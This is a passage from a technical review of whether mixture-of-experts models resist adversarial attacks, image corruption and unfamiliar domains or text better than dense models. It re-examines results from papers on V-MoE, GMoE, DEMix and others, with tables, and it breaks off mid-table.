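The study tests whether a learned combination of specialized experts (an MoE) resists attack better than a fixed combination (an ensemble) or a single model. The single model had the same architecture as one expert and trained on both kinds of scene. The ensembles took the mean or the maximum of the two experts' class probabilities. Both experts ran on every picture, so the study does not test top-k routing, and an MoE or an ensemble used roughly twice as much computation as the single model.

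The researchers attacked the models with FGSM, ten-step PGD, and a universal form of PGD that searches for one noise pattern to add to every image. They built four MoEs on each of two network designs, DeepLabv3+ and FRRN. The table gives results for DeepLabv3+ with a perturbation limit of 0.05. The scores measure the overlap between predicted and true regions, and 100 is perfect.

| Model | No attack | FGSM | PGD | Universal PGD |
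|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, all scenes | 39.44 | 8.27 | 1.04 | 3.60 |
| Highway expert alone | 20.47 | 6.78 | 0.80 | 3.70 |
| Ensemble, mean | 34.23 | 7.36 | 1.28 | 1.20 |
| Ensemble, maximum | 40.79 | 8.26 | 0.83 | 1.70 |
| MoE, one weight per expert | 42.85 | 7.83 | 1.20 | 3.30 |
| MoE, weights per class and extra layer | 44.26 | 13.01 | 2.78 | 1.10 |

The MoE with class weights and an extra layer clearly scored highest under FGSM. It also led under PGD, but scores of 2.78 and 1.04 are both useless in practice. Under the universal attack, all eight MoEs scored lower than the single model of the same design. Pavlitska and colleagues conclude that MoEs are in most cases more robust to both per-image and universal attacks. Their universal-attack results don't support this when MoEs are compared with single models, and are mixed when MoEs are compared with ensembles.

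Percentage drops can be misleading. Under FGSM, the highway expert lost 67% of its score and the single model lost 79%, but the highway expert was less accurate both before and after the attack.

### How routing can hide adversarial examples

A top-k router can also cause gradient-based attacks to miss adversarial examples, a problem researchers call gradient masking. The gradient captures how the loss changes while the route stays the same, but not how it jumps when the router switches experts. Suppose that brightening a pixel lowers the loss from 0.20 to 0.19, at which point the router switches experts and the loss jumps to 3. The adversarial example lies on the brighter side, but an attacker following the gradient would darken the pixel. A model like this can do well under PGD and still be easy to fool by another method.

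Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, deliberately built networks whose outputs can jump when the input changes slightly. These networks keep only the $k$ largest values in each layer's output and set the rest to zero, which resembles top-k routing with single neurons in place of experts. A tiny change in the image can alter which neurons are kept in an early layer, and that can change which are kept in all the later ones. Xiao and colleagues expected these jumps to leave attackers without a usable gradient.

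Their results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, seemed to support this. They used networks that kept a tenth of the values in each layer. After ordinary training, such a network was 13.1% accurate under the most damaging of several attacks, while the same network with standard ReLU units was 0.0% accurate. After training on adversarial examples, the sparse network was 50.7% accurate and the ReLU network 43.6%.

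A year later, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke this defence and 12 others in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). When they ran 400 steps of PGD on a k-winners-take-all network, the loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. Close to an input image, the loss formed a series of plateaus with sudden jumps between them, so the gradient on one plateau did not predict the loss on the next.

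Tramèr and colleagues therefore estimated an average gradient from 20,000 random perturbations of the picture at each step, which showed the overall trend across many plateaus. After 100 steps, accuracy was 0% for the ordinarily trained network and 0.16% for the one trained on adversarial examples. They conclude that the defence had made adversarial training less effective. The attack took about two million gradient computations per picture, compared with 40 for the PGD attack on V-MoE.

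Gradient-based attacks probably miss far fewer adversarial examples on V-MoE than on a k-winners-take-all network. V-MoE switches between experts in only six layers, whereas a k-winners-take-all network switches between individual neurons throughout. V-MoE's errors under PGD also followed the same trend as the dense model's, without the clear advantage that Xiao and colleagues reported for k-winners-take-all. AutoPGD changed many more routes than PGD but did little extra harm, which is some evidence against a large weakness just across the nearest routing boundaries. But AutoPGD also follows gradients, so it could miss the same adversarial examples as PGD.

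### Attacks adapted to routing

*Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest sign of masking in an MoE. The researchers trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with four experts, each a ResNet-18 (a common image network), and a router that selects one expert per picture. They then attacked the classifier in several ways, each with a limit of 8/255. One attack computed its gradients as if the model used a weighted average of all four experts, which removed the jump caused by switching experts. Another held the routing weights fixed and searched for changes that would mislead the experts.

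| Attack | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 92.14 |
| PGD on the whole model | 52.54 |
| PGD with smoothed routing | 46.02 |
| AutoAttack (a group of several attacks) on the whole model | 14.25 |
| PGD on the experts, with routing weights fixed | 3.11 |

Every altered image went through the complete model, including the router. The first and last attacks had the same perturbation limit, so the first could have found the images that the last one did. The model's worst-case accuracy within that limit is therefore at most 3.11%, and the 52.54% accuracy under the first attack mainly reflects an ineffective search. Smoothing the routing closed only a small part of the gap between the two figures.

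Zhang and colleagues interpret these results as a sign that experts are more vulnerable than the router. They may be right, but the results also show that testing with an ordinary attack can greatly overstate an MoE's robustness. Their study has no dense model for comparison, but in Xiao and colleagues' tests, an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 fell to 0.0% accuracy under PGD at almost the same limit. The MoE would look far more robust than that network if tested only with the weakest attack, but it is nearly as vulnerable under the strongest.

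The problem may extend to vision transformers. Zhang and colleagues used small vision transformers as experts on TinyImageNet, where accuracy was 34.53% under PGD and 14.24% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack is also a stronger test than PGD for dense models, so masking may not explain the whole gap.

This makes V-MoE's advantage over ViT-B/32 less certain. Puigcerver and colleagues' only routing-specific attack targeted load balancing, which does not reveal hidden adversarial examples. A repeat of their comparison should include attacks with fixed routes and with gradients averaged over many perturbed images, and apply them to the dense models too. These attacks matter less for the urban and highway study, because its gating network blends the experts smoothly.

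In *Robust Experts*, a partial replication, Pavlitska, Fan and colleagues (2025) did not adapt their attacks to routing either. They replaced parts of ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 with expert layers and trained the networks on CIFAR-100. Under 20-step PGD and AutoPGD, MoEs with standard training were only modestly more accurate than the dense networks, with little or no gain on clean images. The gains were larger after adversarial training. These results point in the same direction as the V-MoE results, but masking alone could produce a modest gain.

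Researchers have also begun to propose expert layers as a defence. *ReMoE* describes one for vision transformers, arguing that attacks corrupt local regions of an image and ordinary transformers then spread the damage. Such a defence needs to be tested with attacks adapted to its routing, for the same reason that k-winners-take-all did.

*Rethinking Sparse Mixture of Experts from a Unified Perspective* (2025) compares several routing methods for vision transformers under attacks that include SPSA, which estimates gradients from the loss at randomly perturbed inputs instead of using the model's own gradients. Ordinary routing, in which each token picks its experts, did poorly under all the attacks. The paper's own method, USMoE, had the highest average accuracy, with 46.2% under PGD, 43.3% under FGSM and 63.9% under SPSA. SPSA was the weakest attack here, which would count against gradient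 masking if it had run long enough. The PGD and FGSM results are more worrying, because PGD should normally do at least as much damage as the single step of FGSM. If both had the same perturbation limit, the higher accuracy under PGD suggests that its search was failing.

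## Image tests with corrupted or unfamiliar pictures

Besides attacking image classifiers, researchers test them under distribution shift in two main ways. One is a corruption benchmark, which damages the classifier's usual test pictures. ImageNet-C, the standard one, takes ImageNet's test photographs and applies 15 kinds of damage, including noise, blur, fog and compression, each at five levels of severity. The scenes and labels stay the same, so any extra errors come from the damage.

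A test of domain generalisation changes the kind of picture instead. For example, a model might train on photographs, paintings and cartoons, then be tested on sketches. DomainBed is a collection of such datasets with common rules for testing. The results below follow its rule that researchers tune each model on spare pictures from the training domains, so the new domain can't influence their choices.

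### Matched models on damaged photographs

Allingham, Wenzel and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse MoEs meet Efficient Ensembles*, compared V-MoE with the dense ViT at six sizes. They pre-trained both on JFT-300M and fine-tuned them on ImageNet. Each V-MoE had 32 experts in a few of its last layers and, in this comparison, ran one expert per token. It needed 3% to 8% more computation than the ViT of the same size, a much closer match than in the adversarial tests of V-MoE.

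The table gives error rates in percent for four of the sizes. The letters stand for base, large and huge, and the number is the patch width in pixels. ImageNet-V2 is a fresh set of photographs collected by ImageNet's original procedure. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs selected because an earlier classifier got them wrong.

| Size | Model | Clean ImageNet | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-A |
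|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B/32 | ViT | 18.65 | 38.02 | 29.89 | 87.00 |
| B/32 | V-MoE | 16.90 | 34.68 | 27.83 | 82.49 |
| L/32 | ViT | 15.38 | 29.57 | 25.32 | 75.32 |
| L/32 | V-MoE | 15.10 | 29.02 | 25.13 | 75.25 |
| L/16 | ViT | 13.37 | 26.68 | 22.04 | 60.92 |
| L/16 | V-MoE | 12.91 | 25.19 | 21.42 | 58.02 |
| H/14 | ViT | 11.99 | 22.45 | 20.08 | 46.99 |
| H/14 | V-MoE | 11.81 | 22.43 | 20.08 | 50.22 |

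At B/32, V-MoE made fewer errors than ViT on corrupted images, and its accuracy fell less from its clean-image level, by 17.8 points compared with 19.4 for ViT. This advantage mostly shrank as the models grew. At H/14, the two were level on ImageNet-C, but V-MoE's error rate on ImageNet-A was 3.2 points higher, a gap of about three standard errors. Allingham and colleagues describe V-MoE as better under distribution shift at the smaller sizes and less consistent at the larger ones.

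The CIFAR-10 results show why one benchmark isn't enough to rank the architectures. On clean pictures, V-MoE-B/32 had an error rate of 1.14% and ViT-B/32 had 1.38%. On CIFAR10-C, the corrupted version, the dense model did better, with 8.97% against the MoE's 11.09%. On ImageNet-C, the MoE did better by more than three points at the same model size. At L/16, V-MoE did better on both corrupted datasets.

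A model that fails on corrupted or unfamiliar pictures does less harm if its confidence also falls. On clean ImageNet, ViT's confidence matched its accuracy better than V-MoE's at every size. On ImageNet-C, the two were close at three of the sizes in the table, and ViT did better at L/32. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models on CIFAR-10 and showed them pictures from other datasets, V-MoE was better at detecting the unfamiliar pictures at every size except L/32. They suggest that ViT estimates its level of uncertainty more accurately, while V-MoE is better at ranking pictures by how certain it is.

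### A large gap under heavy noise

Sun and colleagues report a much larger advantage for an MoE. They compared V-MoE-B/16 with the dense ViT-L/16 on ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise, which adds a separate random amount to each pixel, and they present the result as support for their noise-filter theorem. The figures are accuracies in percent.

| Model | Clean | Severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
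| ViT-L/16, 224-pixel input | 84.33 | 80.65 | 74.19 | 46.57 |
| V-MoE-B/16, 384-pixel input | 84.82 | 82.35 | 77.91 | 59.65 |

The two models are almost equally accurate on clean photographs, which strengthens the comparison. Under the heaviest noise, the MoE loses 25 points and the dense model loses 38, leaving the MoE 13 points more accurate. But the models differ in several ways besides sparsity that could affect how they handle noise.

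One difference is resolution. A 384-pixel image has 2.9 times as many pixels as a 224-pixel image of the same scene. If the researchers added noise at each model's own resolution, V-MoE had 2.9 times as many independent readings of every object, and averaging over them would cut the noise by a factor of 1.7. If they enlarged pictures that were already noisy, V-MoE gained no information, but the enlargement would have smoothed the noise. They don't say which they did.

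Resolution also changes the amount of computation. Sun and colleagues stress that V-MoE uses 114 million active parameters and ViT-L uses 307 million. But with patches 16 pixels wide, V-MoE processes 576 patches per picture and ViT-L only 196. Multiplying patches by active parameters gives about 66 billion operations for V-MoE and 60 billion for ViT-L, so V-MoE probably used slightly more computation per picture. Sun and colleagues conclude that the advantage comes from routing and not from higher total capacity. The active parameter counts can't establish that, and the paper doesn't give V-MoE's total parameter count.

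The models also differ in training recipe and in the depth and width of their backbones. Both used strong augmentation, which randomly alters the training pictures, but each had its own version, and training on altered pictures can itself make a network more tolerant of noise. Gaussian noise is one of ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions and the closest to the theorem's assumptions, so a similar gap may not appear under fog or blur.

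Allingham and colleagues tested nearly the same pair of models, both pre-trained on the same data, and the dense model did better. V-MoE-B/16, running two experts per token, had an error rate of 14.60% on clean photographs and 31.27% on ImageNet-C. The dense model, ViT-L/16, started lower and rose less, from 13.37% to 26.68%. These figures average over all the corruptions, so V-MoE could still have been ahead on Gaussian noise alone. Even so, they make it likely that much of the 13-point gap comes from resolution, training or the choice of noise.

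### Training on some domains and testing on another

The best-known claim that MoEs cope well with new domains comes from Li, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Mixture-of-Experts are Domain Generalizable Learners*. Their model, GMoE, starts from ViT-S/16, a small vision transformer, and replaces the feed-forward networks in the last two even-numbered layers with experts. They argue that late layers handle the high-level parts of objects, and found that this placement worked better than putting experts in every second layer.

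GMoE also has a different router. The researchers worried that an ordinary linear router would group patches by style, sending everything from a clip-art picture to the same experts. Their router scores expert $i$ by the angle between the projected patch $Wx$ and a learned vector $e_i$ for that expert:

$$r_i(x) = \frac{e_i \cdot Wx}{\tau\,\|e_i\|\,\|Wx\|}.$$

The constant $\tau$ controls how sharply the router distinguishes between experts. Dividing by the lengths keeps the router from choosing an expert merely because its vector is long.

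The next table gives accuracy in percent on the unseen domain, averaged over three runs. None of the three models was trained with a special method for domain generalisation.

| Dataset | What changes | ResNet-50 | ViT-S/16 | GMoE-S/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | picture style | 85.7 | 86.2 | 88.1 |
| VLCS | photo collection | 77.4 | 79.7 | 80.2 |
| OfficeHome | picture style | 67.5 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
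| TerraIncognita | wildlife camera's location | 47.2 | 42.0 | 48.5 |
| DomainNet | picture style | 41.2 | 47.3 | 48.7 |
| SVIRO | car model | 85.7 | 89.6 | 90.3 |
| Camelyon | hospital | 93.1 | 91.1 | 93.7 |
| FMOW | world region | 40.6 | 44.8 | 46.6 |

GMoE beat the dense ViT on all eight datasets, by an average of 2.2 points. This consistency is good evidence that adding experts did not make the model worse in new domains. The size of the benefit is less clear. The closest dense model is ViT-S/16, and on DomainNet most of GMoE's lead over ResNet-50 comes from the change of backbone (6.1 points), while the experts add 1.4. The largest gain from the experts, 6.5 points, is on TerraIncognita, where the dense ViT did unusually badly. Two special training methods raised ResNet-50 to 50.0% and 50.4% on that dataset, above GMoE. One of them, Swad, also raised GMoE's accuracy on DomainNet from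 48.7% to 49.6%.

These scores can't be used to work out how much accuracy each model lost outside its training domains, because they leave out accuracy on those domains. Li and colleagues measured both in a separate experiment, where they trained on DomainNet's paintings alone, then tested on other paintings and on the dataset's five other styles.

| Model | Paintings | Clip art | Infographics | Quick drawings | Photographs | Sketches | Mean of the five new styles |
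|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 62.7 | 37.1 | 12.9 | 2.2 | 49.3 | 33.3 | 27.0 |
| ViT-S/16 | 69.0 | 42.7 | 15.9 | 5.0 | 56.4 | 37.0 | 31.4 |
| GMoE-S/16 | 69.3 | 43.5 | 16.1 | 5.3 | 56.4 | 38.0 | 31.9 |

The researchers report that GMoE improved on ResNet-50 by 10.5% on paintings and 42.3% on the new styles, and they take the difference as a sign that GMoE is especially suited to new domains. But the 42.3% is an average of relative gains, and the quick drawings dominate it because accuracy on them rose from 2.2% to 5.3%, a relative gain of 141%. In percentage points, GMoE gained more on paintings (6.6) than on the new styles (4.9). It beat the dense ViT by only 0.3 points on paintings and 0.5 on the new styles. Both models' accuracy fell by between 37 and 38 points when the style changed, so the experts made almost no difference to the size of the fall in this experiment.

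GMoE also has more total parameters than ViT-S/16. The researchers analysed a version with six experts in each MoE layer, which has about 50% more parameters by a rough count. The main results don't include a dense transformer of that size, so extra capacity could explain some of the gain.

### Do experts follow visual attributes?

Li and colleagues attribute GMoE's results to experts that specialise in visual attributes, such as a beak or a wing. In their standard example, a classifier trained on photographs can recognise an elephant by its grey skin, but this shortcut fails on a drawing, where the trunk and large ears remain. Recognising such parts involves conditional rules, such as applying a shape filter if a patch belongs to a tusk. A router that chooses an expert for each patch has the same conditional structure.

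Their theorem puts a cost on learning such a rule with $N$ experts, of which one runs at a time. In simplified form,

$$\text{cost} = (N+1) \times \max(m_{\text{expert}},\, m_{\text{router}}),$$

where $m_{\text{expert}}$ is the number of training examples needed by the expert with the hardest task and $m_{\text{router}}$ is the number needed by the router. Suppose a rule has four branches, a single expert needs 1,000 examples to learn them all, an expert with one branch needs 200, and the router needs 150. The cost is 2,000 with one expert, 1,000 with four and 3,400 with 16. Experts help by dividing up the work, until there are more of them than branches. A second theorem states that a network does well in the new domain if the cost of the rule that holds in both domains is no more than the number of training examples.

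This second theorem assumes that the features of the new domain occur in the training data, at least after the first part of the network has processed them. That may be reasonable for an elephant's ears, but it excludes the truly unfamiliar inputs that the brittleness hypothesis is about. So the theory suggests why an MoE might learn a better rule, but does not cover what happens when its router fails.

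To see what the experts had learned, the researchers made three stylised copies of a collection of bird photographs in which people had marked each body part. They trained GMoE on these pictures and recorded which expert the router ranked highest for the nine patches nearest each part. In one example, two experts handled the background, another handled the wings, beak and tail, and another handled the legs. The model learned this division without being given labels for the parts.

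The division is coarser than one expert per attribute, since wings, beak and tail share an expert. More importantly, the researchers recorded the routes on training images, which can't confirm that a beak in an unfamiliar style reaches the same expert as a beak in a photograph, as the explanation requires. They also didn't switch off an expert in this analysis to test whether accuracy in new domains depends on it.

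### Separating the route from other causes

Corruption tests are good at measuring how far accuracy drops, because they use the same photographs with and without the damage. Domain tests are harder to interpret. Quick drawings may be difficult even for a model trained on them, so a low score may reflect their difficulty as well as the model's unfamiliarity with them. Comparing two models on the same domain removes some of this problem, as does training a reference model on the new domain.

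Neither design shows why an MoE fails under noise. The router may have chosen the wrong experts, the right experts may have handled the noisy patch badly, or earlier layers may have destroyed the useful information before routing. Noise can be expected to change routes. *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which proposes smoothing the switch between experts, proves that random disturbances, if they keep accumulating, eventually push an input across a routing boundary. But the attacks on V-MoE changed many routes with little extra loss of accuracy, so counting route changes would not show how much harm they do.

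Allingham and colleagues found that moving from one expert per token to two changed V-MoE's error on ImageNet-C by no more than 0.3 points at B/32, L/32 and H/14. If noise often sent tokens to a bad expert, adding a second might have reduced the error. The result is weak evidence that misrouting was a small problem, since the second expert may be just as unsuitable as the first. The researchers had also pre-trained all these models with two experts per token, which complicates the comparison.

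A clean comparison would use the same backbone, patch size, resolution, pre-training data, augmentation and fine-tuning for the MoE and the dense models. One dense model should match the MoE's computation per picture, and another should match its total parameters. Researchers would test the models on every corruption and repeat the pre-training, because repeated fine-tuning from one pre-trained network understates the variation between models.

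Even that would only show which model does better. To isolate the effect of routing, researchers could record which experts process each patch of a clean photograph, then force the model to use the same experts for the noisy copy. If accuracy recovered, misrouting would have caused part of the drop. ImageNet-C allows this test because each damaged picture has a clean original. Most DomainBed datasets lack such pairs; a sketch of an elephant, for example, has no matching photograph. The stylised birds do have matching photographs, so researchers could also use them to check whether the model sends a beak to the same expert when the style changes.

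## Language-model tests on unfamiliar text

Any passage of text can test a language model, because the model only has to predict each token from the ones before it. Researchers usually score these predictions by perplexity:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right).$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens and $p$ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A model with a perplexity of 8 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens, so lower perplexity is better.

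### A saving that shrinks outside the training domain

Artetxe, Bhosale and colleagues (2021) ran an early large comparison in *Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts*. They trained six dense models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters and four MoEs with 15 billion to 1.1 trillion. Each MoE has the same layout as a dense model, except that every second layer has 512 experts, two of which run on each token. They trained every model on 300 billion tokens, drawn from a 112-billion-token collection of English books, Wikipedia, news, stories and web pages.

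The researchers held back part of this collection to test the models on familiar text. For unfamiliar text, they used the Pile, a public collection from 22 sources, including patents, computer code, court opinions and chat logs. The table gives each model's perplexities and its training compute in units of $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. Each MoE is directly below the dense model it copies.

| Model | Compute | Familiar text | Pile average | DM Mathematics |
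|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 125M | 0.36 | 20.65 | 21.23 | 12.29 |
| MoE, 15B | 0.43 | 12.58 | 13.97 | 10.51 |
| Dense, 355M | 1.06 | 15.14 | 15.47 | 9.73 |
| MoE, 52B | 1.30 | 9.58 | 11.40 | 8.82 |
| Dense, 1.3B | 3.57 | 12.48 | 12.36 | 8.51 |
| MoE, 207B | 4.53 | 8.76 | 10.28 | 8.28 |
| Dense, 6.7B | 17.12 | 9.82 | 10.05 | 7.66 |
| MoE, 1.1T | 22.27 | 6.80 | 9.11 | 7.63 |
| Dense, 13B | 32.67 | 8.97 | 9.39 | 7.41 |

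Each MoE beat its dense counterpart on all 22 sources, but it also used between 19% and 30% more compute. Artetxe and colleagues therefore estimate how much compute a dense model would need to reach the same perplexity. On familiar text, the smallest MoE scored 12.58, which is 96% of the way from the 355-million-parameter dense model's 15.14 to the 1.3-billion model's 12.48. Going 96% of the way between the costs of those two models, on a logarithmic scale, gives

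$$c_{\text{dense}} = 1.06 \times \left(\frac{3.57}{1.06}\right)^{0.96} \approx 3.4.$$

That is 7.9 times the MoE's own compute of 0.43. On the Pile, the same calculation gives a compute saving of 4.4 times. For the 52-billion-parameter MoE, the saving falls from 15.8 times on familiar text to 4.4 times on the Pile. Artetxe and colleagues report that MoEs matched dense models trained with 8 to 16 times more compute on familiar text, and with 2 to 4 times more on the Pile. The saving also shrank as the models grew.

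An MoE with a compute-saving factor of 2 reaches the dense model's perplexity with half the compute, and it falls behind only when the factor drops below 1. But the two measures of brittleness give different results here. The largest MoE has a lower perplexity than its dense counterpart on both kinds of text, yet its perplexity rises by 34% from familiar text to the Pile, compared with 2% for the dense model. A developer who chose the MoE because of its results on familiar text would still get a better model for new text, but its advantage would be much smaller than those results suggested.

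On DM Mathematics, a set of automatically generated maths problems, the saving disappeared for the largest MoE. It barely beat its dense counterpart, with a perplexity of 7.63 against 7.66. Artetxe and colleagues' formula, which allows for the MoE's extra compute, gives a saving factor of 0.83, so a dense model could have reached 7.63 with about a sixth less compute than the MoE. DM Mathematics is one of 22 sources, and the smaller MoEs still came out ahead on it, with saving factors between 1.2 and 2.0.

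Distance from the training data doesn't fully explain the pattern. The models were trained on English collections, while the Pile's EuroParl section contains European Parliament proceedings in many languages. Yet the largest MoE had a perplexity of 6.92 on EuroParl, compared with 8.63 for its dense counterpart, one of the wider gaps. English web collections contain some text in other languages, and a larger model may retain more of it.

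Some of the Pile is also similar to the training data, which included Wikipedia and an earlier version of the Pile's OpenWebText2 section. The largest MoE had its biggest leads over its dense counterpart on those two sections. Without them, its average lead falls from 0.94 to 0.78.

The savings are in compute, not total size. The 15-billion-parameter MoE and the 13-billion-parameter dense model are similar in total size, but the dense model, trained with 76 times as much compute, is far better on both kinds of text. MoEs could win the equal-resource comparison by Li and colleagues, where the test text came from a different distribution than the training text. This suggests that an MoE's advantage at equal size can persist under some shift, but the shift may have been mild because both sets were mostly web text, maths and code.

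None of this shows that bad routing caused the saving to shrink. An MoE with 512 experts per layer can store a great deal about news and web pages, and this knowledge won't help with a maths problem even if every token reaches the best available expert.

The MoEs had more serious problems when Artetxe and colleagues fine-tuned them on particular tasks. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, fine-tuning lowered the 207-billion-parameter MoE's accuracy from 70.5% to 42.2%, but raised its dense counterpart's from 58.4% to 74.1%. The researchers fine-tuned the MoEs exactly as they did the dense models, and they note that MoEs may need a different method. A fine-tuning method that works for dense models can therefore damage an MoE, but the experiment didn't test how well MoEs adapt with a method designed for them.

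### One expert for each kind of text

In these MoEs the router determines what each expert learns, so it is hard to tell how unfamiliar a text is to a given expert. In *DEMIX Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) decided in advance which text each expert would train on. Their models have eight experts in every layer, one for each source: short news sentences, news articles, computer science papers, medical papers, court opinions, web pages, Reddit comments and Amazon reviews. During training, all of a document's tokens go to the expert for its labeled source. All sources share the attention blocks.

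The researchers trained these DEMix models and dense ones for about 48 hours each, with the same compute per training step. The largest dense model has 1.3 billion parameters, and the DEMix model with the same number of active parameters has 7.0 billion in total. One set of dense models was trained on the sources in their natural proportions, and a "balanced" set was trained on equal amounts of each. The balanced models are the fairer comparison, since DEMix was also trained on equal amounts.

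The DEMix experts specialise strongly. Gururangan and colleagues took the smallest model and switched off the expert for each source in turn. The other seven experts could do little to compensate, and average perplexity on the missing expert's source rose from 18.2 to 28.5, close to the 30.6 average for models that had never trained on that source.

The team then tested the models on eight new sources, including tweets, commercial contracts, computer code, old books and COVID-19 papers. New text has no matching expert, so they tried two solutions. The first uses one expert for the whole source. The second combines the experts' outputs, giving expert $j$ the weight

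$$g_j = \frac{\pi_j\, p(\text{text so far} \mid j)}{\sum_i \pi_i\, p(\text{text so far} \mid i)}.$$

The prior $\pi_j$ is the expert's weight before the model has seen any of the text. If a medical expert and a news expert have equal priors, and the medical expert gives the text so far four times the probability that the news expert does, their weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The prior can be an average of the weights for earlier passages or an estimate from a sample of the new source.

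The table gives average perplexities. The model sizes are those of the dense models.

| Model | Familiar sources, 1.3B | New sources, 125M | New sources, 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 13.8 | 25.9 | 17.8 |
| Dense, balanced | 13.6 | 25.3 | 17.1 |
| DEMix, one expert | 13.8 | 28.8 | 21.1 |
| DEMix, equal weights | – | 27.2 | 20.1 |
| DEMix, weighted, prior from earlier passages | – | 21.9 | 17.1 |
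| DEMix, weighted, prior from a sample | 13.4 | 21.4 | 17.0 |

On familiar sources, a single expert did about as well as a dense model. On new sources, its perplexity at the largest size was 23% higher than the balanced dense model's, which clearly supports the brittleness hypothesis. The researchers tried all eight experts on each new source and reported the best result, so a router that chose the best expert for every source would have done no better. The loss therefore came from the experts' narrowness rather than from misrouting.

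The weighted mixture removed the deficit, but its lead over the balanced dense model shrank from 3.4 points at the smallest size to nothing at the largest. The version that scored 17.0 had also used about 100,000 tokens of text from each new source to set its prior. Equal weights helped much less, so it matters which experts the model combines. But the model must run all eight experts on the text to work out their weights, which removes the main attraction of an MoE.

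DEMix is an extreme case. Tian and colleagues found that the inputs of different experts in ordinary MoEs overlap heavily, so sending a token to the wrong expert should usually hurt performance less than it does in DEMix. An ordinary router also chooses experts separately for each token in each layer, so it can combine several experts within one document.

### Translation with two dense rivals

*Investigating the potential of Sparse Mixtures-of-Experts for multi-domain neural machine translation* (Chirkova, Nikoulina and colleagues, 2024) compares an MoE with two dense models, one that needs the same computation and one of nearly the same total size. The MoE has ten experts in every second layer and runs two per token. Half of the training text came from the general web and the rest from specific domains such as law, medicine, patents and film subtitles. The test text from unfamiliar domains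 included software manuals, the Koran and Wikipedia sentences.

The table gives German-to-English translation results in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation. It gives computation in billions of operations for a short sentence.

| Model | Total parameters (millions) | Computation | Familiar domains | New domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, equal computation | 69 | 0.57 | 40.6 | 29.9 |
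| Dense, equal size | 160 | 1.44 | 41.9 | 30.4 |
| MoE | 170 | 0.57 | 41.7 | 30.4 |

On new domains, the MoE beat the dense model of equal computation by 0.5 points and tied with the one of equal size. In the other two directions, the equal-size dense model was slightly ahead, scoring 26.0 to the MoE's 25.6 for English to German and 32.2 to 32.0 for English to French. The MoE's gain therefore seems to come from capacity, with routing having little effect either way. Although the MoE performs fewer operations than the equal-size dense model, it was slower on an A100 graphics processor, taking 35.2 seconds to translate a test set in large batches, compared with 32.3 for the dense model.

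Training data made far more difference than architecture. A small dense model trained only on the specific domains scored 21.2 on the new domains least related to them. It scored 26.5 when general web text made up half of its training data. On the same test, the larger dense model scored 26.9 and the MoE 27.0.

Chirkova and colleagues also tested misrouting directly by labelling film subtitles as patents. Some of their models receive a label for each sentence's domain, and one of these has a separate router for each domain. The wrong label lowered that model's score on the subtitles from 30.1 to 17.6. An MoE that received the label only as an extra token in the sentence fell from 30.5 to 24.7, and the larger dense model, which received it in the same way, fell from 30.8 to 26.7. The wrong label therefore harmed all three models, but it did the most harm to the one that used it to choose a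 router.

The researchers reduced the damage from wrong labels by relabelling a random half of the domain-specific training examples as general text, which made the models depend less on the label. The version with separate routers then lost 2.6 points from the wrong label, down from 12.5, and its score with the correct label didn't fall. The larger dense model lost 1.0 point.

### Misspelt and reordered text

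Total size can also affect how much typing errors lower a model's score. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) reports that at a typing-error rate of 10%, the small models in the Gemma family lost 9.9% of their score and the large ones lost 3.7%. If an MoE handles misspelt text better than a dense model that uses the same amount of computation, the MoE's larger total size may be the reason.

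The tokeniser, which cuts text into tokens, is another possible cause. Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, found that very different architectures declined along nearly the same curve under word-level noise, such as dropped words, but diverged under character-level noise. They explain that one wrong character can make the tokeniser split a word into different pieces, which disturbs the input more than losing the whole word. They also found that eight text encoders with widely different responses to noise responded nearly identically after the same short course of extra training. A gap between an MoE and a dense model from different developers could therefore come from their tokenisers or training objectives.

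The probes that Sun and colleagues trained on T5-small avoid both of these problems because they all take their input from the same frozen model. When the researchers swapped adjacent words twice per sentence, the dense Lasso probe lost 5.0 points on MNLI, while the MoE probes lost 2.1 to 3.2. No probe lost as much as one point on SST-2 or AG News, so the results on those tasks are too close to tell the designs apart.

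### Harder questions and restyled reviews

*MoE-RBench* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) compared complete language models in three main pairs: Switch-base, which runs one of 32 experts per token, with T5-base; MoLM-350M with Pythia-410M; and LlamaMoE-3B with OpenLlama-3B. The models in each pair have similar active parameter counts, so the MoE has many more parameters in total. The researchers fine-tuned every model on each task before testing it.

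In one task, SNLI, the models judged whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. SNLI-hard leaves out the questions that a model could answer from superficial cues, such as a telltale word. Chen and colleagues call this an adversarial test, but nobody searched for these models' weaknesses, so it is closer to a test of distribution shift than to the attacks on image classifiers. In the other task, the models judged whether film reviews in SST-2 were positive or negative. The researchers then repeated the test on ten altered versions of the reviews, including paraphrases in the style of tweets, Shakespeare, the Bible and poetry.

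The table gives accuracy in percent, with the ten altered versions averaged.

| Model | SNLI | SNLI-hard | SST-2 | SST-2, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base | 91.0 | 80.2 | 93.8 | 88.8 |
| Switch-base (MoE) | 92.0 | 82.4 | 94.5 | 90.2 |
| Pythia-410M | 89.2 | 77.4 | 92.4 | 87.0 |
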